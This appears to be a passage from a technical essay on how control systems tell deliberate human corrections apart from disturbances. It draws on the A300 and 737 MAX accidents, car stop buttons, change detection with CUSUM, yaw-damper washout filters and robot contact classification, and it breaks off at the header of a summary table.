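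A pilot pushing on the column could override the autopilot's control of the elevators, but the autopilot still controlled the stabiliser. In the worked example, the push corresponds to the fan heater and the stabiliser to the controller's running total. The aircraft stayed off its climb path, so the autopilot kept moving the stabiliser. It moved 7 degrees in about 18 seconds, but for a while this hardly affected the flight because the elevators were counteracting it.

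The crew had other channels. The cockpit recorder picked up what was probably the pitch trim switch at 11:14:20, 11:14:34 and 11:14:39, but this switch had no effect whenever an autopilot was on. The crew could also have changed the mode, which amounts to changing the reference. The captain pointed out twice more that the aircraft was in go-around mode. Leaving that mode required selecting a new one for both the vertical and the sideways guidance. Pressing the landing mode button, which the commission estimates the crew did, had no effect.

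At 11:14:49 the first officer disengaged both autopilots, but the stabiliser stayed where it was. Two seconds later he reported, "Sir, I still cannot push it down." As the aircraft slowed and its nose rose, the stall protection increased the thrust, which pitched the nose up further. The captain took over and pushed the column fully forward, then gave up the landing and applied more thrust. The nose reached 52.6 degrees above the horizon, and the aircraft stalled. It crashed at about 11:15:45, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

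After an incident in 1985, Airbus designed a change that disconnects the autopilot when a pilot applies 15 kilograms-force (about 147 newtons) to the column in pitch. Force on the column then also served as a signal to the autopilot, but the change did not cover go-around mode. After two more incidents, at Helsinki in 1989 and Moscow in 1991, Airbus issued a bulletin in June 1993 that extended the function to go-around mode above 400 feet. The accident aircraft had the earlier change but not the later one. Airbus had marked the bulletin "Recommended", and China Airlines planned to modify its flight computers when they next needed repair, but none went in for repair before the accident.

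The commission concluded that the later change would have disconnected the autopilots and kept the aircraft out of this situation. That seems right, since the first officer pushed for a long time and started well above 400 feet. But the commission warns that the autopilot on a modified A300 can still trim against the pilot during a go-around below 400 feet.

It also criticises the crew's understanding of the autopilot and the training behind it. But the column was hard to understand because the same push had different effects in different autopilot modes. While the autopilot was capturing the approach path, the A300 let pilots assist it by pushing on the column, and the commission suspects that this led the crew to believe they could override it throughout an approach. The aircraft also did not warn the pilots that they and the autopilot were steering towards different goals.

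### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 had the kind of channel that the A300 lacked. When a pilot pulled the column back while the electric trim was lowering the nose, switches under the column stopped the trim. Pulling therefore moved the elevators and also kept the stabiliser from counteracting them.

Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* recounts that Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, to the 737 MAX for certification reasons. MCAS trimmed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. It was meant for manoeuvres in which a pilot would be pulling back, and the column cutout would have stopped it just when Boeing wanted it to act, so MCAS bypassed the cutout. Pulling back still moved the elevators, but it no longer affected MCAS's trim commands.

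The thumb switches for electric trim remained, and MCAS did respond to those. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee, reprints the bulletin that Boeing sent to pilots after the first accident. According to the bulletin, a faulty sensor could cause the system to trim the nose down for up to 10 seconds at a time. Pilots could stop and reverse this with the switches, but it could start again 5 seconds after they let go, because MCAS was still reading the same false angle from the same sensor.

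This meant the pilots had to undo each burst in full. If each burst moves the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees and the pilot reverses only 2, then after four rounds the stabiliser is 2 degrees further nose-down than when it started, and the pilot has to compensate with the column.

Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Java on 29 October 2018. Its pilots had repeatedly trimmed against MCAS while pulling on the column, and Fortune (2018) reports that the aircraft stayed in stable flight until the final dive. In about the last 30 seconds, the data seemed to show the crew trimming more weakly, and the aircraft lost about 5,000 feet in 20 seconds. The column also became harder to pull, and Fortune notes that a separate system on the 737 stiffens it when the instruments indicate a stall. One false signal may therefore have worked against the pilots through both MCAS and the column.

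On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, on 10 March 2019, the left sensor's reading became wrong 10 seconds after the nose lifted for take-off, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*. The crew had Boeing's instructions and used the cutout switches, which disconnect the trim motor. This stopped MCAS but also took away the pilots' electric trim. Their remaining option was to turn the stabiliser by hand, but this failed because the aircraft was flying too fast, according to The Independent, which drew on the investigators' account from that year. The pilots then switched the power back on, which let both them and MCAS use the motor again.

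Investigators disagree about how much the crew could have done. Ethiopia's final report gives repeated nose-down commands from MCAS as the probable cause. The NTSB, the American accident investigator, objected to parts of that report, and Aviation Week quotes its view that the crew could have recovered the aircraft with the procedures available at the time. Both can be true, because working channels existed but each was either temporary or disabled something the pilots needed. The crew had to find the right sequence within six minutes while the aircraft gained speed.

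The NTSB also found that the sensor failed because its vane broke off after hitting something, most likely a bird. MCAS could not detect this, because a broken vane and a high angle of attack produced the same signal.

### When something else uses the channel

A channel meant for human commands can also pick up disturbances. During a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, inertia presses the pilot's arm back on the control stick, and a force sensor in the stick registers this as a command. McRuer and Johnston report that crews of some Navy aircraft generally switched command augmentation off for the launch because of this. Friction can also cause a false command when no hand is on the stick. If a worn feel spring stops short of its neutral point, the sensor attached to it keeps sending a small command.

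In a helicopter, a gust can enter the control loop through the human channel. The gust moves the aircraft, the pilot's body lags behind, and their hand moves the stick. The patent *Desensitizing Helicopter Control Response To Inadvertent Pilot Inputs* describes a circuit to counter these short stick movements. The circuit has to rely on how long a movement lasts, because gusts and deliberate corrections can both come through the stick.

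Sometimes the channel disappears. McRuer and Johnston mention stick grips that came off in the pilot's hand, along with the force sensor, because maintenance crews had failed to secure them. The Apache's computer guards against some faults of this type by comparing its two crew members' stick sensors and disengaging the pitch augmentation if the readings do not match.

Participants in an online exchange about AI safety discussed a simple version of the problem. One had designed a safety layer for AI agents with an off-switch that sends the agent a 0 or a 1 at each moment. Another asked how the agent could tell whether a person had pressed the button or a rock had fallen on it. The designer answered that the agent does not need to distinguish them, because any press should stop it. He did not trust a learned classifier to tell people from rocks in every future emergency, and he preferred to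 accept that a rock might occasionally stop the agent.

No agent could do better with only that one bit, because the rock and the person produce identical measurements. A camera might help, and the designer's argument then depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose that rocks press the button 100 times for every time a person does, that a needless stop does 1 unit of harm, and that ignoring a person does 10,000. For each human press, a classifier that recognises every rock but mistakes 2% of people for rocks prevents 100 units of harm from needless stops and adds an expected 0.02 × 10,000 = 200 from ignored people, so stopping for every press is better. If a needless stop does 50 units of harm, the same classifier prevents 5,000 units and still adds 200, so it is well worth using.

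The designer's case is therefore strong for a machine that can stop safely at any moment, such as the agent running a paperclip factory, his example elsewhere in the exchange. It is weaker for an aircraft close to the ground, where an autopilot that disengages because of a bump creates a new danger. For the factory, he also proposed physical barriers and keeping unauthorised people out. A cover over the button would similarly protect it from the rock, without requiring the agent to recognise anything.

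## Separating corrections by timing, duration and size

A person and a gust may push on the same stick at different times, for different durations or with different force. Designers use timers, thresholds and simple codes to tell them apart.

### Windows, holds and patterns

A window is a period, agreed beforehand, in which the loop stops correcting. Suppose that pressing a button freezes the heating in the worked example at 20 for four steps. A fan heater that adds 4 degrees then holds the room at 24 for those four steps. If the fan heater is still running when the window closes, the room cools through 22 and 21 towards 20, as before. The window only postpones the cancellation unless the loop also takes 24 as its new reference. MCAS's five-second pause after the pilots trimmed expired in the same way. A window also lets through any disturbance that arrives while it is open, so if gusts come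 at random and the window is open 5% of the time, 5% of them get through.

Under United Nations Regulation No. 171, which covers driver assistance, how the system resumes speed control depends on which pedal the driver used. If the driver brakes harder than the system, it must not resume speed control until the driver takes a separate action. If the driver accelerates harder than the system, it resumes by itself, still using the current maximum speed. The difference fits the likely reasons for each input, since a driver who brakes may have seen something the system did not detect, while one who accelerates is often just overtaking.

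A persistence test counts an input only if it lasts longer than a set time. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Theft Protection and Rollaway Prevention* (2011), a proposal from the American road safety regulator, describes crashes in cars whose stop button used such a test. The button stopped the engine at once when the car was stationary, but in a moving car the driver had to hold it for up to three seconds, so that an accidental touch would not cut the engine. A car at 100 miles per hour travels about 134 metres in three seconds. In August 2009, a floor mat apparently trapped the accelerator of a borrowed Lexus near San Diego, and four people died in the crash. The investigator listed the three-second delay, which was not indicated on the dashboard, among the significant factors. In a fatal crash two years earlier, the driver of a runaway Toyota Camry had pushed the button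 several times without knowing that it had to be held.

NASA engineers quoted by NHTSA observed that in an emergency, people go back to the brief button press that has always worked, and that it fails however often they repeat it. Each release restarts the timer, so ten presses of 0.3 seconds don't turn the engine off, even though they are unlikely to be accidental. NHTSA proposed requiring drivers to hold the button for half a second, whether the car is moving or stationary, with the engine off within one second of the first touch. An industry guideline allowed the required hold to be anywhere from half a second to two seconds for a moving car.

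Requiring a pattern of presses can make accidental inputs much rarer without a long hold. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that keep their lane without the driver's help, requires protection against switching the system off by accident and suggests a long press, a double press or two simultaneous inputs. If accidental presses occur independently at a rate λ, pairs within a time w of each other occur at a rate of about λ²w. With one accidental press every 10 hours and a one-second limit, a false double press would occur about once in 360,000 hours. The presses are not independent if, for example, a sliding bag bounces on the button. A longer code would be harder to produce by accident, since random bits match a ten-bit code about once in 1,000 tries. But the person has to remember the code, possibly in the kind of emergency in which drivers forgot to hold a button.

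### Thresholds and dead zones

A controller with a size threshold responds only to inputs above it, so it can miss a weak correction or respond to a strong disturbance. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. Suppose that bumps in the road produce forces at a steering wheel that average zero, with a standard deviation of 10 newtons, and that deliberate corrections to the left average 30 newtons, with the same standard deviation. With a threshold of 15 newtons to the left, the controller responds to 6.7% of the bumps and misses 6.7% of the corrections. If the threshold is raised to 30 newtons, it responds to only 0.13% of the bumps but misses half of the corrections.

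Designers can improve on this trade-off by adding other information. Regulation No. 157 requires a steering threshold that combines force with duration and varies with signs of the driver's attention, such as where the driver is looking. A push from someone watching the road is more likely to be deliberate, so a lower threshold is reasonable. Regulation No. 171 limits the force needed to override the system's steering to 50 newtons. By contrast, the 15-kilogram threshold on the A300's column worked in some autopilot modes and not in others, so the same force did not always have the same effect.

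A dead zone can also apply to the loop's error. It then preserves weak pushes and cancels most of a strong one, nearly the opposite of a threshold on measured force, which lets strong pushes through. If the controller in the worked example acts only when the error exceeds 1 degree, a push of +1 survives in full. A push of +4 raises the room to 24 degrees, and the controller brings it down to 22 and then 21, where it stays.

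Dead zones on the error can also save on adjustments, as *Algorithmic Statistical Process Control* (Vander Wiel, Tucker and colleagues, 1992) describes for machine tools. If every adjustment has a fixed cost, the cost of an error grows with its square, and the process wanders in a certain random way, the cheapest policy is to leave the machine alone until a running average of its deviations crosses a limit. The controller then makes one adjustment to offset the predicted deviation. As a side effect, small human corrections stay in place, and so do small disturbances.

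### What waiting costs

A light push on a vibrating arm doesn't produce a clean signal the way a button press does. Statisticians study how long it takes to notice such a push as a problem of quickest change detection, in which the readings follow one distribution until an unknown moment and another afterwards. Before the change, the detector raises a false alarm once every g readings on average. The aim is to keep the detection delay after the change short for a given g.

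Page proposed the standard method, CUSUM, in 1954. For each reading x, the detector computes the logarithm of how much likelier x is with a correction than without one. It adds this to a running total, W, and never lets the total fall below zero:

W ← max(0, W + log[p₁(x)/p₀(x)])

The alarm sounds when W reaches a threshold h. If the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and the correction shifts it by θ, each reading contributes θx − θ²/2. This averages −θ²/2 before the correction, which keeps W near zero, and +θ²/2 afterwards. The second figure is D, the Kullback-Leibler divergence per reading, so W climbs to the threshold in roughly h/D readings. As *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) recounts, Lorden proved that a threshold of h gives at least e^h readings between false alarms on average. Setting h = ln g is therefore enough,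 and

delay ≈ ln(g)/D

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the formula in terms of evidence. Avoiding false alarms requires ln g units of evidence, and each reading supplies D units. The paper applies this to detecting when a language model starts to make things up, and estimates D at about 3.5 per token from a signal of 33 numbers. At that rate, detection would take fewer than three tokens even with g = 10,000.

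Lorden showed in 1971 that no detector can beat this delay by a fixed fraction as g grows, and Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal for every g. Both results concern the worst-case average delay over all possible times of the change and all possible readings before it. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, explains that he needed a worst case because no detector with a given g is fastest for every possible time of the change.

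Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2009) computed the delays numerically in *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions*. For g = 10,000, the computed delays compare with the formula as follows.

| Shift, in standard deviations | D per reading | ln(g)/D | Computed delay of CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 18 | 14.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 74 | 48.6 |
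| 0.1 | 0.005 | 1,842 | 605 |

The formula overestimates the recognition time mainly because ln g is a safe threshold, higher than necessary. For a shift of one standard deviation, a threshold of 7.4 is enough to give g = 10,000, whereas ln g is 9.2. The approximation is less accurate for faint shifts, but the general pattern still holds, and a correction half as strong takes more than three times as long to recognise.

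Making false alarms rarer adds little to the detection delay. For a shift of one standard deviation, each tenfold increase in g, the average number of readings between false alarms, adds about 4.6 readings to the delay. At ten readings per second, g = 10,000 means a false alarm about every 17 minutes. Reducing that to one false alarm a year adds only about 2 seconds to the delay.

A plain persistence test is a poor substitute for CUSUM when readings are noisy. Suppose the test requires twelve positive readings in a row. Noise alone produces such a run about once in 8,190 readings. After a shift of one standard deviation, 84% of readings are positive, but a single negative one restarts the count, so the average wait is about 44 readings. CUSUM needs about a third as many because a negative reading only lowers its total. A stop button that worked the same way would lose only a little of its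 count at each release, so a driver's repeated short presses would add up.

The calculation above assumes that the size of the correction is known in advance. If it isn't, the detector can try a range of sizes and keep the best fit. Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, prove that under certain conditions, as false alarms become rare, such a detector reaches the same limit. If gusts and deliberate pushes produce the same readings, D is zero and the detector cannot tell them apart however long it waits.

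### Where the evidence goes

The loop does not wait for the detector. In the worked example, it halves the effect of a steady push on the output at every step. Take a push of one standard deviation and a detector that treats each error as a fresh reading. The shift is 1, then 0.5, then 0.25, and the evidence in each reading falls with its square:

½(1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3

The detector needs about 9.2 in total evidence, but it gets at most 0.67 on average, however long it runs. By the eighteenth step, less than four millionths of the push remains in the output. For the errors to supply 9.2 in total, the push would have to be 3.7 standard deviations, and three quarters of the evidence would come from the first reading.

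Liang and colleagues give the general condition. Fading evidence can still be enough if D falls more slowly than 1/n, where n is the number of readings since the change, because the total then keeps growing fast enough. Their guarantee fails when D falls as 1/n. If a loop halves the push at every step, D falls by a factor of four each time, which is far faster than 1/n.

Evidence of the push remains in the controller's effort, which must match the push to cancel it, and in the residual, where the push appears at full size.

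| Step | Push left in the output | Change in the controller's effort | Push in the residual | Evidence from single errors, total | Evidence from the residual, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.63 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 1 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.125 | −0.875 | 1 | 0.66 | 2.0 |
| 18 | 0.000004 | −1.00 | 1 | 0.67 | 9.5 |

With integral action, the effort is a running total of past errors, so a detector that stored every error and had the control rule could reconstruct the residual. A detector that looks at each error separately cannot. The effort is the easier signal to watch. On the A300 at Nagoya, for example, the stabiliser had moved 7 degrees while the flight path still showed little change. The residual is better for a detector because the push appears in it at full size from the first reading, while the effort takes several steps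 to build up.

Vander Wiel and colleagues used this approach at a General Electric plant that made polymer resin in batches. The plant adjusted the amount of catalyst to keep the resin's viscosity on target, which hid changes in the process. For one reactor, they calculated what each batch's viscosity would have been with the catalyst held constant, and this estimate dropped sharply from batch 84. They recommend using feedback to reduce predictable variation while monitoring the whole system separately for unexpected causes that engineers can find and remove. A person's correction would also show up in this monitoring, but the engineers would need other information to know not to remove it as a fault.

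The residual is only as accurate as the model of the controller's own effect. At the plant, a rule of thumb held that an extra gallon of catalyst changed viscosity by 0.75 units, but Vander Wiel and colleagues settled on 1.5. After a change of 4 gallons, the two figures give residuals that differ by 3 units, which could be mistaken for a push or hide one.

Even if the controller recognizes every human correction, it has already cancelled the push by the time the alarm comes. It must then restore its earlier effort and move its reference to match what the person wanted. The person may have let go by then, after feeling the arm resist for eighteen steps.

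### Yielding first or classifying first

A loop that detects an unexplained push needs time to work out the cause. It can yield at once and resume if the push turns out to be a disturbance, but this leaves the system exposed to every disturbance during the delay. If it instead resists until it has enough evidence of a correction, anyone trying to correct it has to push against it for just as long.

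Let N_d and N_c be the numbers of disturbances and corrections per hour. Let c_d be the average harm from leaving a disturbance unopposed during the delay, and c_c the average harm from resisting a correction. Yielding first is safer if

N_c c_c > N_d c_d

Suppose a dragging cable tugs a workshop robot 60 times an hour and a person corrects it twice an hour. Yielding to a tug loses 1 second of work, and resisting a person loses 5. Yielding first then loses 60 seconds an hour and resisting first loses 10, so the robot should classify each force before yielding. Now suppose one correction in fifty comes from someone trying to free a trapped hand, and the workshop counts resisting it as equal to 3,600 lost seconds. Resisting a correction then counts as about 77 lost seconds on average, or 154 an hour, which is more than the 60 lost by yielding first. A few urgent corrections can therefore make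 yielding first the better choice even when disturbances are much more common.

The two UN regulations differ in a way that fits this rule. Regulation No. 171 covers systems whose drivers must keep their attention on the road, so a turn of the wheel is usually deliberate. The driver's input has priority during an override. Under Regulation No. 157, the driver may be using a screen while the car drives itself, so a nudge is more likely to come from a knee or an elbow. Steering input has to pass the test of force and duration before it counts. The car may also reduce or suppress an input that would cause an imminent collision, and it may delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre until the danger has passed. In those moments, yielding to a mistaken input could do more harm than resisting a correct one.

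Robots that work beside people usually classify a contact before choosing how to react. *A Data-Driven Approach for Contact Detection, Classification and Reaction* (2021) uses neural networks to detect contact and judge whether it was intentional. The robot moves away from accidental contact and follows an intentional push. It also models the contact its own task requires, so that pressing on a workpiece does not count as a touch. *The path towards contact-based physical human-robot interaction* (2024) reviews similar designs, including one that combines a force sensor at the robot's hand with the currents in its motors, and lists stopping as a possible response to accidental contact. In all of these designs, the robot gives up its planned motion whichever way it classifies the contact, so a wrong classification is less dangerous than if one of the responses were to push on.

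Yielding also gives a more accurate measurement when the model is poor. Suppose the heating in the worked example is 20% stronger than the controller assumes. If the loop cancels a push of 4 degrees, the residual rises by only 3.3 degrees, but if it holds the heating constant, the output rises by exactly 4 degrees because constant heating cannot distort the comparison.

The time available for this depends on how fast an unopposed disturbance does damage. A crosswind that accelerates a car sideways at 0.5 metres per second squared moves it about 0.6 metres in 1.5 seconds, but 2.25 metres in 3 seconds, which is enough to put it in the next lane. A loop with so little time can yield partially by freezing its integral action and keeping the rest of its control action. A steady push then moves the output a limited distance and holds it there, as it did with the robot arm. A disturbance of the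 same size can push the output no further, and a person's correction stays in place while the detector collects evidence.

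## Separating corrections by frequency

An unwanted swing of an aircraft's nose reverses every few seconds, while a turn the pilot commands continues in one direction. Designers use this difference to keep a yaw damper from opposing the pilot's turns.

### The washout filter

They put a filter between the sensor and the damper, which engineers call a washout filter:

H(s) = s/(s + 1/τ)

A first-order high-pass filter with a time constant of τ seconds passes a fraction ω/√(ω² + 1/τ²) of the amplitude of an oscillation at ω radians per second. This fraction is close to 1 for fast oscillations and zero for a signal that never changes. If the signal jumps and then stays constant, the filter's output also jumps, then shrinks to 37% of its initial value after τ seconds and 5% after 3τ.

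MathWorks' *Yaw Damper Design for 747 Jet Aircraft* uses a simplified model of a Boeing 747 in cruise. Without a damper, the model tends to swing from side to side and rock at the same time, a motion known as Dutch roll. *Computing Open-Loop Eigenvalues*, another write-up of the same example, gives the motion a frequency of 0.947 radians per second and a damping ratio of 0.035. A full swing therefore takes about 6.6 seconds, and each swing is 80% as large as the one before.

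Feeding the yaw rate straight back to the rudder with a gain of 2.85 raises the damping ratio to about 0.45, so each swing is 4% as large as the last. A brief movement of the ailerons normally leaves a 747 banked and turning, but with this damper the aircraft doesn't stay in the bank, and MathWorks expects pilots would dislike that. Adding a washout filter with τ = 5 seconds and changing the gain to 2.34 restores the normal turn. The damping ratio falls to 0.305, a little short of the design target of 0.35, and each swing is now 13% as large as the last.

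The choice of τ is a compromise. At the 747's Dutch roll frequency, a 5-second washout passes 98% of the signal and advances its phase by 12 degrees. A 1-second washout would pass only 69% and advance the phase by 47 degrees, so much of the rudder's effort would come at the wrong moment. But *Aircraft Dynamics and Classical Control Design* points out that a long τ makes the damper interfere with the start of a turn. The textbook uses 1 second for its F-16 model, whose Dutch roll is about twice as fast as the 747's. In one version of that design, the yaw damper and a roll damper together raise the damping ratio from 0.2 to 0.71.

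The filter also makes the damper ignore steady disturbances. In the one-line model of a damper from earlier, with pedal input p, gust effect g, rudder effect G and damper strength K, the washout changes the yaw rate to

yaw rate = (G p + g)/(1 + G K H)

The pedal and the gust are still divided by the same quantity. At zero frequency H is zero, so both have their full effect. With GK = 3 and τ = 5 seconds, a steady pedal input produces 25% of its full turn at once, 42% after 5 seconds, 72% after 20 seconds and 96% after a minute. Yaw caused by uneven engine thrust builds up through the same percentages. The damper's opposition takes longer to fade than the filter's 5-second time constant suggests, because the aircraft turns faster as the opposition weakens, and the filter passes on that change too.

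A higher gain would not help. Unless something else in the loop integrates, the factor of H makes the loop gain L zero at zero frequency, so S is 1 there. Integral action would have the opposite effect, cancelling the constant inputs that the washout leaves in place. A pilot or another control loop has to trim out the uneven thrust.

### Estimating the force on a robot arm

On a robot arm, the signal to filter is the outside force, which many arms have no sensor to measure directly. The controller can instead work it out from the motor torques and the arm's motion. Newton's law gives the outside torque if the acceleration is known, but calculating acceleration from position readings amplifies their noise. A momentum observer avoids this by comparing the arm's momentum with the momentum that the motors should have produced.

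Take a single joint with inertia J and speed v. The motor applies torque τ_m, gravity and friction take away g, a person adds τ_h, and contact with the task adds τ_t. The momentum p = Jv then changes at the rate

dp/dt = τ_m − g + τ_h + τ_t

The controller keeps its own prediction of the momentum, p̂. It knows τ_m and has a model of g, and it uses its current estimate z for everything else:

dp̂/dt = τ_m − g + z

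z = K(p − p̂)

K here is the observer's gain. Subtracting the two rates and multiplying by K leaves

dz/dt = K(τ_h + τ_t − z)

In the algebra of s, this is

z = K/(s + K) × (τ_h + τ_t)

The estimate z follows the outside torque with a short delay. *A Data-Driven Approach for Contact Detection, Classification and Reaction* uses a gain of 50 per second, at which z reaches 63% of a sudden push in 20 milliseconds and 95% in 60. A higher gain shortens the delay but lets through more noise.

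An arm with several joints needs one more term, because its inertia changes with its posture. If M is the inertia matrix, q̇ the joint velocities and C the matrix describing how moving joints push on each other, then M changes at the rate C + Cᵀ. The momentum Mq̇ therefore changes at the rate τ_m + Cᵀq̇ − g plus the outside torques, and the rest of the derivation is unchanged. *Steerable and Reactive Grasping Through Modular Design with a Three-Point Interface* (2026) gives the observer in this form and uses it to decide when a robot's fingers have touched an object.

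The observer estimates the sum of the person's torque and the task's torque, and no choice of K separates them. Errors in the model of gravity or friction also enter the sum. If the true friction is 2 newton-metres higher than the model predicts, the estimate z settles 2 newton-metres away from the true outside torque.

Some designers leave it to the person to separate corrections from disturbances. *MOMO* (2026) describes a robot system that people can teach by touch, speech or a graphical interface. It estimates contact forces along the whole arm and ignores those below 7 newtons. While the robot is checking for deliberate pushes, its collision stop is off because a push could trigger it.

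### Slow pushes and sharp knocks

A person guiding a robot arm usually applies force more gradually than a collision does. Li, Ye and Wu (2019), in *A Virtual Sensor for Collision Detection and Distinction with Conventional Industrial Robots*, used this difference to build a detector for ordinary industrial arms that relies only on motor currents and joint positions. They had five people push the end of an arm five times each, and they struck it with a rubber hammer to imitate accidents. The force of the pushes rose smoothly and was mostly at low frequencies, while the hammer blows were short and covered a much wider range of frequencies.

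The detector runs two momentum observers side by side. One is the low-pass observer derived above, which responds to pushes and blows alike. The other adds a high-pass stage:

z* = K₁/(s + K₁) × s/(s + K₂) × (outside torque)

This second stage is a washout filter, doing for the robot what it does for the yaw damper. Together, the two stages form a band-pass observer, which weakens everything below a lower limit and above an upper one. Li and colleagues took 4.6 hertz as the lower limit, from earlier studies, to remove slow pushes. They set the upper limit at 19.5 hertz to remove noise. Their rule then sorts what the observers report:

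| Band-pass estimate | Low-pass estimate | Duration | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| At or above its threshold | Any | Any | Collision |
| Below its threshold | At or above its threshold | Long enough | Contact |
| Below its threshold | At or above its threshold | Too short | Disturbance |
| Below its threshold | Below its threshold | Any | Normal work |

After a collision, the robot moves the struck link away from the blow. After a contact, it pauses and lets the person guide it, then resumes work 2 seconds after the force stops.

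The filter's cutoff at 4.6 hertz is gradual. With these limits, it passes about 11% of a push that varies at 0.5 hertz, 40% at 2 hertz and 81% at its peak near 9.5 hertz. The band-pass threshold in the experiments was 6.5 newton-metres, so a push that varies at 0.5 hertz would have to reach about 60 newton-metres to count as a collision, but one at 2 hertz would have to reach only about 16. Li and colleagues observed this effect when people pushed hard. The band-pass estimate rose considerably because deliberate pushes contain some high frequencies too.

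The robot's own errors can be mistaken for human guidance because both occur at low frequencies. When nobody touched the arm, the interference in the estimates was mainly in that range. Without a good friction model, it made the low-pass estimate very inaccurate but hardly affected the band-pass one. Even after compensating for friction, the researchers set the low-pass thresholds at 9 newton-metres for one joint and 6 for another. A hand pressing half a metre from the first joint would have to exert 18 newtons to be detected. The duration test removes brief errors, but a friction error that exceeded the threshold for as long as a push would be classified as human contact.

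Li and colleagues warn that the detector is rarely completely accurate and should serve only as an aid to judgment. They identify fast intentional contacts and slow unintentional ones as a problem for further research. If someone knocks the arm aside to save a colleague's fingers, the rule would probably label that fast correction a collision. It would probably treat someone who leans on the arm without noticing as guiding it. Both errors can occur even when the observers work perfectly, because the rule assumes that deliberate contact is slow and accidental contact is fast.

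An earlier method uses the force spectrum directly. Kouris, Dimeas and Aspragathos (2018), in *A Frequency Domain Approach for Contact Type Distinction in Human-Robot Collaboration*, take a short sliding window of force readings, calculate how much of the force lies in a chosen frequency range, and classify the contact as a collision if the result is too large. Bargsten and Kirchner (2023), in *Actuator-level motion and contact episode learning and classification using adaptive resonance theory*, explain that the 2018 version also uses the rate of change of this quantity to detect impacts sooner. Detection took less than 10 milliseconds, but for force in one direction and with a dedicated force sensor.

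The spectral test depends on those conditions. In *Fast Contact Detection and Classification for Kinesthetic Teaching in Robots*, Salt Ducaju, Olofsson and colleagues (2022) tried it on a compliant arm that was inserting a cylinder into a hole, using only the sensors built into the arm's joints. Collisions and human help both produced spikes between 10 and 100 hertz, so the test could still detect contact but could no longer reliably distinguish a collision from help.

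The researchers kept the spectral test to detect contacts and used the direction of the force to classify them. A fixed obstacle can only push back against the arm's motion, so a force in the direction of motion must come from a person. If the force opposes the motion, the program checks how close the two are to exactly opposite and classifies the contact as a collision if they are close enough. On 210 contacts not used for tuning, the method correctly classified 93.3% of collisions and 88.9% of human interventions. Its accuracy on human interventions ranged from 85.2% to 96.2% across four operators.

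The direction rule can fail too, because a person who puts a hand in front of the arm to stop it pushes straight against its motion, as a wall would. The researchers set the threshold to favour recognising collisions, since a robot that mistakes an obstacle for a teacher could learn the wrong path. That choice is reasonable for reprogramming a path, but poor if the most important correction is "stop".

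A hard pull can cause a similar problem. *Compliance while resisting* (2025) defines an impact as a force that exceeds either a size limit or a frequency limit, so a slow pull still counts as an impact if it is strong enough. In the paper's example, an impact reaches six times the force of a human pull and thirty times its frequency.

### Learning the difference from examples

A neural network trained on labelled contacts can replace hand-set limits. In *A Data-Driven Approach for Contact Detection, Classification and Reaction*, Lippi, Gillini and colleagues first take the output of a momentum observer and subtract the torque that the task should produce. They estimate the task torque from five demonstrations without human contact, such as an arm wiping a table with a sponge. They use the remainder as their estimate of the human torque, though it also includes any error in the task model.

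One network then detects whether a person is touching the arm, and another classifies whether the touch is intentional. Both receive only the strength of the contact over time, not its direction, so they must rely on the kinds of difference that Li and colleagues used. The researchers trained the second network on 15,647 samples taken every 0.02 seconds, about five minutes of contact with a single person, and tested it on that person and four others.

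| | Person in the training data | Four new people |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional samples recognised | 3,979 of 4,114 (96.7%) | 21,041 of 23,688 (88.8%) |
| Accidental samples recognised | 1,826 of 2,381 (76.7%) | 7,016 of 10,685 (65.7%) |
| All samples classified correctly | 89.3% | 81.6% |

The network therefore classified about a third of the accidental samples from new people as intentional. The overall scores also overstate its accuracy because most samples were intentional. A program that labeled every sample "intentional" would score 63.3% on the first person and 68.9% on the new people. The network's advantage over that program fell from 26 percentage points on the first person to about 13 on the new people.

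The scoring is harsh in that it treats every sample separately, including those at the start of a contact, when the network does not yet have enough data on how the force develops. This affects short contacts most, which may explain some of the weakness on accidental ones. It is less likely to explain the drop between people, since the researchers scored both groups in the same way. People push and bump differently, and five minutes with one person does not cover that variation. The network that detects contact, which has an easier task, fell only from 93.7% to 88.7%.

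Newer classifiers score higher, but on different tasks. In *Multi-Class Human/Object Detection on Robot Manipulators using Proprioceptive Sensing*, Hehli, Heiniger and colleagues (2025) trained a network to tell whether a robot arm had hit a dummy human arm, a plastic tube or an aluminium bar. It was 91.11% accurate and recognised all 30 contacts with the dummy. The tests varied the objects' positions but repeated the robot motions used in training. Detecting contact with a person is valuable for safety, but it doesn't show whether the person meant to touch the robot.

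Song, Liang and Zheng (2026), in *TATIC*, assume the opposite, that a contact means something. Their network sorts brief pushes into five instructions: guide, yield, slow, stop and switch target. Its macro-F1 score, which weights each instruction equally and is 1 for perfect classification, is 0.904. The set has no category for an accident, so the network classifies any bump that passes the contact threshold as one of the five instructions.

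In *Active Contact Sensing for Robust Robot-to-Human Object Handover* (Li, Shao and Hsu, 2026), the robot has to decide when to let go of an object it is handing to someone. If the robot moves only downwards, a firm grip and an accidental touch from below can produce the same force. The robot moves the object slightly up and down, because a gripping hand resists in both directions while a hand just touching the object resists in only one. It lets go once its model gives 99% confidence that the person can support half the object's weight and push half a newton each way. In tests with 12 people and 30 objects, the method succeeded in 97.5% of handovers, over 30% better than two methods that only monitored the force.

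| Work | What it tells apart | Result | What an accidental bump by a person would count as |
|---|---|---|---|
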